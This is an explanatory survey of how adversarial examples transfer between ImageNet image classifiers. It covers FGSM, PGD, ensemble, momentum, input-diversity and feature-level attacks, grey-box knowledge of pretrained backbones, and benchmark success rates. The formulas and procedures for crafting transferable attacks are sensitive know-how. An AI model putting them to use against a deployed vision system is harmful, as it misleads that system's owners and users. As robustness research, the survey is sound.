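# How adversarial examples transfer between ImageNet-pretrained networks, and how grey-box attacks fare with incomplete knowledge

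## Adversarial examples, pretrained networks and what an attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration: a network labels an image "Panda", someone adds a change too small for the eye to notice, and the network then gives a wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name and reported that adversarial examples made on one network often worked on others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different images. This is called *transfer*. It lets an attacker make an adversarial example on their own model, the *surrogate model*, and then send it to the *target model*, whose insides they can't see.

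In computer vision, the surrogate and the target may have a lot in common, because developers rarely train an image classifier from scratch. Instead, they download a public network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and adapt it to their own task. Only a limited number of these networks are popular, so an attacker who identifies the right one, whether by guessing or by systematic probing, already has a large part of the target. Researchers' measurements of how useful that part is, compared with the whole target, differ widely.

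### Backbones and heads

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The *backbone* turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the *head*, often a single layer, turns the features into a score for each class. ResNet-18, a small and very common network, has 11,689,512 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) and produces 512 features per image, according to Birchfield (2026) in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. Its original head maps those features to the 1,000 ImageNet categories. To tell ants from bees, Chilamkurthy (2017), in *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, the official worked example for the PyTorch software library, replaces that head with one that has two outputs. The new head has 1,026 parameters, and the other 11.2 million or so come with the downloaded network.

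How the developer then trains the network affects how much an attacker knows about it. With a *frozen backbone*, training changes only the head and leaves the downloaded weights as they were. In *full fine-tuning*, training can change every weight in the network. A frozen ants-and-bees classifier is therefore public except for about one parameter in 10,000. After full fine-tuning, the attacker knows the weights that training started from but not how far it has moved the model away from them.

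The main reason to reuse public weights is a shortage of data. Birchfield trained classifiers to separate cats from trucks with 30 training images in total. A network trained from scratch classified 63.6% of test images correctly. A small backbone that had first learnt to separate airplanes from automobiles reached 69.5% when frozen and 76.7% when fine-tuned. A frozen ImageNet ResNet-18 with a new linear head reached 98.1%. Birchfield adds that this last comparison isn't quite fair, because ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle. The same goes for the ants and bees, which are a small subset of ImageNet.

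Reuse also saves computing time. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 network designs on 12 datasets. Fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average to come close to its best result, while training from scratch took 19,531, about 17 times as many. Freezing the backbone takes even less computation, since the network has to compute each image's features only once. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) trains only small heads on frozen ImageNet backbones for this reason, because its method refits the model many times.

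Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, and higher accuracy than a frozen backbone in 179. Some of the differences were tiny. On a dataset of car models, their best network scored 93.3% fine-tuned and 92.7% from scratch. With very little data (47 to 800 images in all), a frozen backbone did as well as fine-tuning or better. The frozen version also did better in Chilamkurthy's example, with 94.8% against 92.8% for the fine-tuned one, though that is a difference of only three images out of roughly 150 in the validation set.

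An attacker can't assume that a developer has frozen the backbone or that they have fine-tuned it. Developers have more reason to fine-tune when their images are specialised. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, concludes that tasks such as detecting rare diseases often need partial or full fine-tuning. For satellite images, *CGEarthEye* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning gained more than 2% on one hard dataset and less than 0.8% on two others. Its main evaluations used frozen backbones because computing power was limited. Better public backbones can reduce the need to fine-tune. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), a frozen DINOv3 backbone with a linear head identifies 99.7% of flowers correctly, which leaves little for fine-tuning to add. The same backbone identifies only 82.0% of aircraft models correctly.

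### How to make an adversarial example

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights to bring the error down. An attack runs the same computation on the pixels and pushes the error up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

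$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, $x'$ is the adversarial version, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

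Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in its most harmful direction changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Researchers still dispute whether this fully explains adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list several rival accounts and objections to most of them, but note that FGSM works in practice regardless.

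The formula above is for an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) compares the two, which differ only slightly. The targeted version computes the loss for $t$ and changes the pixels to lower it.

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

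FGSM takes a single step, and its inventors built it to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The gradient at the original image is a poor guide once the image has moved some distance. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with the current image written out in the gradient, one step is:

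$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after $k$ steps is $x^k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, so $x+S$ contains every image within the budget of the original $x$. The projection $\Pi$ moves an image outside that set to the nearest point in it. With a per-pixel budget, this means clipping each pixel to within the budget of its original value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. A pixel that moves in the same direction four times reaches the limit, and the projection cancels a fifth move in that direction. A second clip keeps each value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

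Attackers often run PGD several times, each from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is largely why PGD has become a common benchmark for white-box attacks. PGD is also used in the leading defence, *adversarial training*, which generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

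Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker without the target's weights can't compute the target's gradient directly. Attackers usually use the surrogate's weights in the formula instead and rely on the resulting examples to fool the target too. This may work because different networks learn similar features.

### What the attacker knows

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, complain that researchers describe attackers' knowledge too loosely for anyone to compare their results. They propose sorting it into information about the model, the data, the training and any defences. When the target grew out of a public network, it helps to split the model information further, because the attacker may have the weights the developer started from and lack the weights the developer ended up with. That gives six items, and the three customary labels fall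 on them roughly like this:

| The attacker has | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the layout of the layers) | yes | maybe | no |
| Pretrained weights of the backbone | yes | maybe | no |
| Fine-tuning data | usually | maybe | no |
| Training method, including what stayed frozen | usually | maybe | no |
| Final weights of the target | yes | no | no |
| Query access (sending images, seeing answers) | yes | maybe | maybe |

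The items aren't independent. If the attacker knows that the developer froze the backbone, then knowing the architecture and the pretrained weights means knowing the whole network except the head. The same two items are less useful, by an unknown amount, after full fine-tuning.

Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box attacks vary. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes an attacker who can query the model but knows nothing else about it as black-box. Zhang and colleagues class query attacks as grey-box, because each answer reveals something about the target, and reserve black-box for attacks that rely on transfer alone. NIST's own definitions aren't entirely consistent. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, and an attacker who has the model's parameters without that data counts as grey-box. But its description of white-box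 attacks on classifiers requires only the architecture and parameters, which is all that FGSM and PGD need.

An attacker described as black-box can also know a lot about the target. Mądry and colleagues describe a transfer attacker as someone who knows the rough architecture and the training data, and treat such attacks as black-box. One of their attacks used an independently trained copy of the target network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum judge that this attacker had the architecture, the training data and the original training procedure, which most people would now call grey-box. Describing an attack by what the attacker knew is therefore safer than relying on its original label.

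Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, tested one model at all three levels. They took a public ResNet-50 backbone and replaced its head with a private memory, which stored the features of the ImageNet training images. To label a new image, the model compares its features with the stored ones and takes a weighted vote. The model got 64.1% of clean images right. The authors then ran PGD with three kinds of attacker:

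- Using a different public network, ResNet-18, the attacker brought accuracy down to 55.2%. Orhan and Lake call this black-box.
- With the exact backbone but not the memory, the attacker brought it down to 17.0%. This is their grey-box case.
- With both the backbone and the memory, the attacker left it at 0.1%.

Knowing the backbone let the attacker lower accuracy by a further 38 points here, and knowing the private part lowered it by another 17. But the conditions favoured the grey-box attacker. The backbone was frozen, and the target sorted images into the same 1,000 categories that the backbone had originally learnt, which is rarely true of a network adapted to a new task. The "black-box" attacker also had some knowledge of the target, since both networks were ResNets trained on ImageNet.

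### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial examples that fool a given model. That leaves open which images go into the count. Let $f$ be the target model and take $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and adversarial versions $x_i'$. Two common versions of the untargeted rate, with # meaning "the number of", are:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{N} \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

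An attack's success rate can be measured over all images, counting every wrong answer, or only over the images the model classified correctly before the attack. In Orhan and Lake's black-box test, accuracy under attack was 55.2%, so the first rate is 44.8%. But the model already misclassified 35.9% of clean images. If the attack corrected none of those errors, the second rate is only about 14%. For the grey-box attack, the two rates are 83% and about 73%. The choice of rate matters most for weak attacks, and attacks with incomplete knowledge are often weak.

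Fenaux and Kerschbaum warn that the usual rate "can be deceiving" for this reason. They suggest squaring it and subtracting the square of the error rate on clean images, so that an attack that does no better than leaving the images unchanged scores zero. By that measure, Orhan and Lake's black-box attack scores 0.07 and their grey-box attack 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also list a transfer rate, the proportion of adversarial examples that work on other models. This rate will usually be higher if a study counts only the examples that first fooled the surrogate.

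Budgets also vary between papers, as do the scales used to state them. A budget of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 equals 0.031 on values from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known ImageNet example has a budget of 0.007, which is the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image after their network rescales the pixel values. On the 0-to-1 scale, that change would be 0.004. Orhan and Lake divide the largest pixel change by the largest pixel value in the image, so their budget of 0.06 allows a change of about 15 levels out of 255 in an image with a fully bright pixel, and less if the brightest pixel is darker.

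Fenaux and Kerschbaum ran into these problems when they tried to compare four transfer attacks on undefended ImageNet models. The average success rates were 93.5%, 79.7%, 72.4% and 19.1%. The first attack could change each pixel by up to 10/256 and the last by up to 8/256. The second could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and the third had no stated budget. The target networks also varied, and the 19.1% came from only one. The choice of target alone can change the average considerably. The third attack succeeded 89.6% of the time on ResNet-152 but 45.4% on Inception-v3.

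The remaining difference is the attacker's goal, which isn't always obvious from the results. Forcing one chosen label out of 1,000 is harder than causing any mistake, so a targeted success rate of 20% may reflect a stronger attack than an untargeted rate of 50%. Orhan and Lake ran targeted attacks but reported plain accuracy, which counts any wrong label as an error. When an attack failed to produce its chosen label on the network it was run against, they used the clean image in the test set instead.

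## Transfer between ImageNet classifiers in the laboratory

Until 2016, researchers had mostly measured transfer on small datasets such as handwritten digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured it on ImageNet, using five public networks they downloaded. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side, and the three ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, have shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers. The researchers chose 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, made adversarial examples on one network at a time and tried them on the other four.

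Untargeted examples transferred well. The success rate averaged about 80% over the 20 pairs of different networks, ranging from 61% (GoogLeNet to ResNet-152) to 95% (VGG-16 to GoogLeNet). The attack always worked on the surrogate itself.

But Liu and colleagues made large changes to the images. The root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, was about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack with today's common budget of 16/255 can't exceed 16. When they kept the RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6, the examples still fooled the surrogate every time but fooled other networks at most 16% of the time. Random noise with an RMSD of about 23 also caused errors, on 14% to 33% of images depending on the network. Some of the errors in the 80% would therefore occur with any disturbance of that size.

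Targeted examples rarely transferred. The surrogate assigned the target label to every image, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. Their *ensemble attack* looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\, J_i(x')_t\Big)$$

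where $J_i(x')_t$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label $t$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. At each step they computed an update for each of four surrogates, added the four together and changed the image by the total. The fifth network was the target.

With this method, ResNet-50 gave the chosen label for 46% of images when it was the target, ResNet-101 for 43%, ResNet-152 for 38%, VGG-16 for 24% and GoogLeNet for 11%. The RMSD had risen to about 31, but single-surrogate attacks of the same size succeeded on only 0% to 5% of images, so the larger perturbation doesn't explain the gain. The rates may be higher on the ResNets because each had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relatives among theirs. The untargeted version succeeded on 94% to 100% of images with a smaller RMSD of about 17.

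The same researchers then sent 400 adversarial images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They didn't know its training data or its networks, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Most of the untargeted examples worked, though they give no exact figure. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture to 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on an ensemble. It gave labels close to the chosen target to 2% and 18%, respectively. For example, it labelled a picture of rose hips, altered to pass for a stupa (a Buddhist shrine), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

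Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was related or close, and they didn't send Clarifai any images with random noise for comparison. The ensemble images were also more distorted than the VGG-16 ones (an RMSD of about 31, compared with 24), which may partly explain the gap between 57% and 76%. Distortion is a less likely explanation for the 18%, since random noise never produced the chosen label on their five networks. Other researchers have since tested more commercial services.

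### Transfer within and across architecture families

Knowing only the target's general type would help an attacker if adversarial examples transferred better between networks of the same type. Liu and colleagues found no such advantage in their untargeted tests. Examples made on one ResNet fooled another ResNet 81% of the time on average, and fooled VGG-16 or GoogLeNet 83% of the time.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reached the opposite conclusion with 18 ImageNet networks from seven families (306 ordered pairs). With an iterated version of FGSM, untargeted transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, between DenseNets (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block), and between the two VGG networks. Transfer to other families was often much worse. The budget was 0.3, apparently on a scale from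 0 to 1, which would allow a change of about 77 levels out of 255. The near-100% rates within families therefore apply to very visible changes.

VGG was the exception, as examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to all the other families. VGG-16 was also among the best surrogates in Liu and colleagues' results. Transfer didn't always work as well in reverse. For example, VGG-16 examples fooled Inception-v2 far more often than Inception-v2 examples fooled VGG. Su and colleagues suggest that all the later designs build on VGG's plain convolutional layers, but they didn't test this idea.

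The two studies used different attacks and different copies of the networks, so it's hard to say which difference caused their results to disagree. In both studies, all the networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which gave the attacker a hidden advantage.

### Why transfer happens and why it is partial

A made-up example with four inputs shows how an attack can work on one model and fall just short on another. Suppose the target is a linear model with weights (2, 1, −1, 1). It labels the image correctly as long as its output stays above a threshold, and the output is currently 0.4 above it, a distance called the *margin*. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

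A white-box attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight. An attacker without the target's weights applies the same rule to a surrogate with weights (1, 2, −2, −1).

| Input | Target weight | White-box change | Effect on margin | Surrogate weight | Transferred change | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
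| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | | | −0.3 |

The white-box step lowers the margin by 0.5, which takes it below zero, so the attack succeeds. The transferred step lowers it by 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.1, so the attack fails. The two models have weights of opposite sign on the fourth input only, so the transferred step moves three inputs the right way and one the wrong way. With a larger budget of 0.14 per input, the transferred step lowers the margin by 0.42 and succeeds. If the models had differed on the first input instead, where the target's weight is 2, a transferred step of the original size would have lowered the margin by only 0.1.

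Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the general rule. Close to the original image, a network's loss behaves roughly like a linear function, with the gradient in place of the weights. Let $\nabla_x \ell$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\nabla_x \hat\ell$ the gradient of the surrogate's. For a budget $\varepsilon$ on the overall length of the change (not on each pixel), the transferred attack raises the target's loss by

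$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell^{\top}\, \nabla_x \ell}{\lVert \nabla_x \hat\ell \rVert_2} \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. Dividing the left side by the right gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This cosine, called *gradient alignment*, is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the four-input example it is 5/√70, or about 0.60, so with this kind of budget a transferred step would do about 60% of the white-box damage. The per-input version in the table also gives 60% (0.3/0.5), though the two ratios needn't agree in general.

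In Demontis and colleagues' account, transfer depends on two factors besides alignment. The first is the size of the target's gradients, since a target whose loss rises steeply is easier to fool whatever the surrogate. The second is how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were trained on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, the attack is likely to exploit quirks of that surrogate. Simpler, more strongly regularised models tend to vary less, so they make better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, which are much smaller problems than ImageNet.

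The ImageNet measurements don't neatly fit Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, in which adversarial examples transfer because the changes line up with the weights of different models. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair, and took this as evidence against the account. Yet a single step along the surrogate's gradient, with an RMSD of about 23, fooled the other networks 75% to 93% of the time.

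This is less surprising given that the steps were large and that cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, though small, are well above chance. Two random directions in an image with 150,528 pixel values would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Even so, by the formula above, a transferred step of RMSD 23 with a cosine of 0.03 is equivalent to a white-box step of only about 0.7. The paper's small white-box attacks used 1.2 to 1.6, although these weren't meant to be the smallest changes that would work. The gradients at the original image probably explain only part of the transfer.

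Liu and colleagues changed one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. For each of five networks, they mapped the region of this plane where the network still labelled the image correctly. The edges of these regions, the *decision boundaries*, lined up well across the networks, and all of them were closer to the original image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large enough step along that gradient therefore made every network mislabel the image, even though the other networks' gradients pointed in different directions. Networks also often made the same mistake. When untargeted adversarial examples made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

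The same maps help to explain why some adversarial examples fail to transfer. VGG-16 had a small hole inside its correct region that the other networks lacked, so an adversarial example in that hole would fool only VGG-16. No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, which helps to explain why a single step rarely reaches a chosen label. The maps cover only one photograph and two of more than 150,000 directions, so they illustrate the idea but don't prove it.

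### How attackers improve transfer

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but often weaker on other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran more than 100 attacks under the same conditions for their review and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026). With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, one-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Ten smaller steps raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered the rate on VGG-16 to 36.5%, because they fitted the image to details of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 doesn't share. Most later methods try to prevent this overfitting.

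**Momentum.** The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

$$g^{k+1} = \mu\, g^{k} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g^{k+1})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts every step on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade (with $\mu = 1$ they don't). Suppose $\mu = 1$ and a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1. An ordinary iterated attack would reverse direction at the third step. With momentum, the total is still 4, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. This smooths out brief reversals, which are more likely to come from features specific to the surrogate than from ones the target shares. In the benchmark, momentum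 raised transfer to VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

**Input diversity.** Before each step, the attacker randomly resizes a copy of the current image and pads it to a fixed size. They compute the gradient through this copy and use it to update the current image. Because the size and padding vary between steps, the attack favours changes that work at many positions and scales. Adding input diversity to momentum raised the transfer rate to 71.0% on VGG-16.

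**Translation invariance.** This method looks for a change that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. The attacker could compute a gradient for each of many shifted copies, move each gradient back into place and average them, but this is slow. A convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image in nearly the same way, so the gradient for a shifted copy is nearly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging many shifted versions of one gradient is the same as blurring it, so the attacker computes one gradient, blurs it with a Gaussian filter and uses the result to update the image. In the benchmark, adding this method to momentum left the success rate on VGG-16 unchanged at 57.9%. It helped more against some defences. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which tries to clean the image with a generative model before classifying it.

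**Feature-level losses.** The attacks above all push down the surrogate's score for the correct label. A feature-level attack works on a layer in the middle of the network, because different networks are more alike in the features they compute there than in how they turn them into labels. The simplest version records the layer's features for the original image and then pushes the altered image's features as far from them as the budget allows. A refinement, the *feature importance-aware attack*, first works out which features matter:

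1. The attacker hides random parts of the image, many times over.
2. For each masked copy, they compute how strongly each feature affects the output, and they average the results. Features that matter only by accident in one copy tend to cancel out.
3. They use the averages as weights and change the image to reduce the weighted total, which suppresses the features that support the correct label.

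P2FA, a more recent attack of this type, fooled VGG-16 97.9% of the time.

### Transfer rates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for most untargeted attacks. Their targets included *vision transformers*, which split an image into patches and combine information from across the image, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over it. ViT is the original vision transformer and Swin is a later one. The table shows untargeted success rates, in per cent, for attacks that all used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

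| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| Momentum and translation invariance | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 27.5 | 41.4 |
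| P2FA (feature-level) | 100.0 | 97.9 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| MEF (seeks flat regions of the loss) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS (many transformed and perturbed copies) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer is no longer rare. Iterated FGSM fooled ViT 7.5% of the time, while OPS, the strongest attack in the table, fooled it 90.6% of the time. Using an ensemble of surrogates, as Liu and colleagues proposed, still helps. A momentum attack built on four convolutional surrogates fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% when built on ResNet-50 alone, but the best single-surrogate attacks now do much better. Attacks built on a ViT surrogate fooled ResNet-50 between 25% and 77% of the time.

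Targeted transfer has also improved since 2016. L2T, which searches for a good combination of image transformations at every step, has the best average in the benchmark. With 300 steps on ResNet-50, it produced the chosen label 80.5% of the time on VGG-16, 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

These rates depend on conditions that may not hold outside the laboratory. Many recent attacks need a lot of computation because they compute gradients for many copies of the image at each step. Wang and colleagues also warn that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an attacker couldn't save as an ordinary image file. They found that a number of newer attacks do no better than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons. They add that the PyTorch project has released newer ResNet weights that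 are harder to fool than the originals. An attacker who correctly guesses that the target is a ResNet-50 may therefore still have different weights from the target's.

### Adversarially trained targets and surrogates

In the table's last column, even the weakest attacks seem to fool the adversarially trained network about 40% of the time, and most stronger ones barely improve on that. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong answer as a success, so this network probably misclassifies close to 40% of the images without any attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained a comparable network, a ResNet-50, which misclassified 39.4% of clean ImageNet images. If the benchmark's network has a similar error rate, momentum added almost nothing to it, while OPS added about 20 percentage points.

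*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoided this problem by counting only images whose predicted label changed, and it used a stricter budget of 4/255. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded 90.1% of the time against a standard ResNet-50 and 2.9% of the time against an adversarially trained one. The other nine transfer attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded between 1.0% and 2.8% of the time. AutoAttack, a white-box attack, succeeded 43.8% of the time against that network, so nearly all of the attacker's success here depended on having the target's weights.

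All of those surrogates had standard training. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They adversarially trained 36 network designs with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They tested transfer with four small networks as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number under attack means better transfer.

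| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% |

Against adversarially trained targets, switching the surrogate increased the drop in accuracy from 16 points to 51. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on an object's shape and parts instead of fine texture, and that different networks share these features. They support this with images showing which pixels mattered most to a few networks. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feathers and background. These images are suggestive, but a few examples can't establish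 the cause.

Djilani and colleagues also found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against adversarially trained targets, though the gain was smaller, at about 6 points on average. Against a standard ResNet-50, however, replacing a standard surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the success rate by 35 points on average. The attack budgets may explain why the studies conflict on standard targets. An adversarially trained surrogate pushes the attack towards broad, visible features, and changing those probably takes more than 4/255. Djilani and colleagues' surrogate was also one of the most robust available, while Awad and colleagues trained theirs with a mild budget. Neither study varied both the attack budget and the surrogate's robustness, so this explanation is untested.

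When the surrogate and target belong to the same family, a surrogate with standard training can work better than an adversarially trained one. In Awad and colleagues' results, a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. Standard training also gave the better surrogate when a small EfficientNet was used against a large one (14.4% against 22.9%) and a small ViT against a large one (33.9% against 39.5%). The result reversed when DenseNet-121 was used against the large ViT, which has a very different design: the standard version left accuracy at 53.1% and the adversarially trained version left it at 34.6%. An attacker who knows the target's family can therefore do well with an ordinary public network from that family, at least when the target also had ordinary training.

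## Transfer when the attacker lacks the target's data and labels

In most laboratory tests on ImageNet, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same images and use the same labels. An attacker facing a private model may have neither its training images nor its labels. Shared images help attacks transfer because networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same features, including accidental ones that are predictive only in that dataset. Shared labels also help, because an attack that pushes an image out of the surrogate's "gorilla" class crosses a boundary that the target has too.

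In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues list 18 attacks and mark only two as tested with surrogate and target models trained on separate images. One of the two comes from the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, and both used the same labels for surrogate and target. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used surrogates and targets that shared both training images and labels, so the high success rates they report may not carry over to a target trained on private data.

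### Removing the overlap

Jalwana and colleagues wanted to measure transfer when the attacker doesn't know the target's training images, labels or number of labels. They downloaded about 2 million images from services such as Flickr and Google. They chose 25 categories from these, removed irrelevant pictures by hand and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images per category. Ten of the categories, such as "food" and "ball game", don't exist in ImageNet.

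Jalwana and colleagues used a *universal* attack, in which one perturbation has to work on many images. They trained a *generator*, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation, to fool several surrogates at once. They then measured how far its perturbations lowered the accuracy of three public ImageNet networks. For comparison, they repeated the attack with public ImageNet networks as surrogates, which gave the attacker the target's training images and all its labels. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

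| Surrogates | Separate images, 14 classes | Separate images, 25 classes | Shared images, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With 25 classes, losing the overlap weakened the attack by 4, 10 and 14 points. Having few surrogates and few classes weakened it more. A single surrogate that could only distinguish one category from everything else lowered accuracy by 20.5 points.

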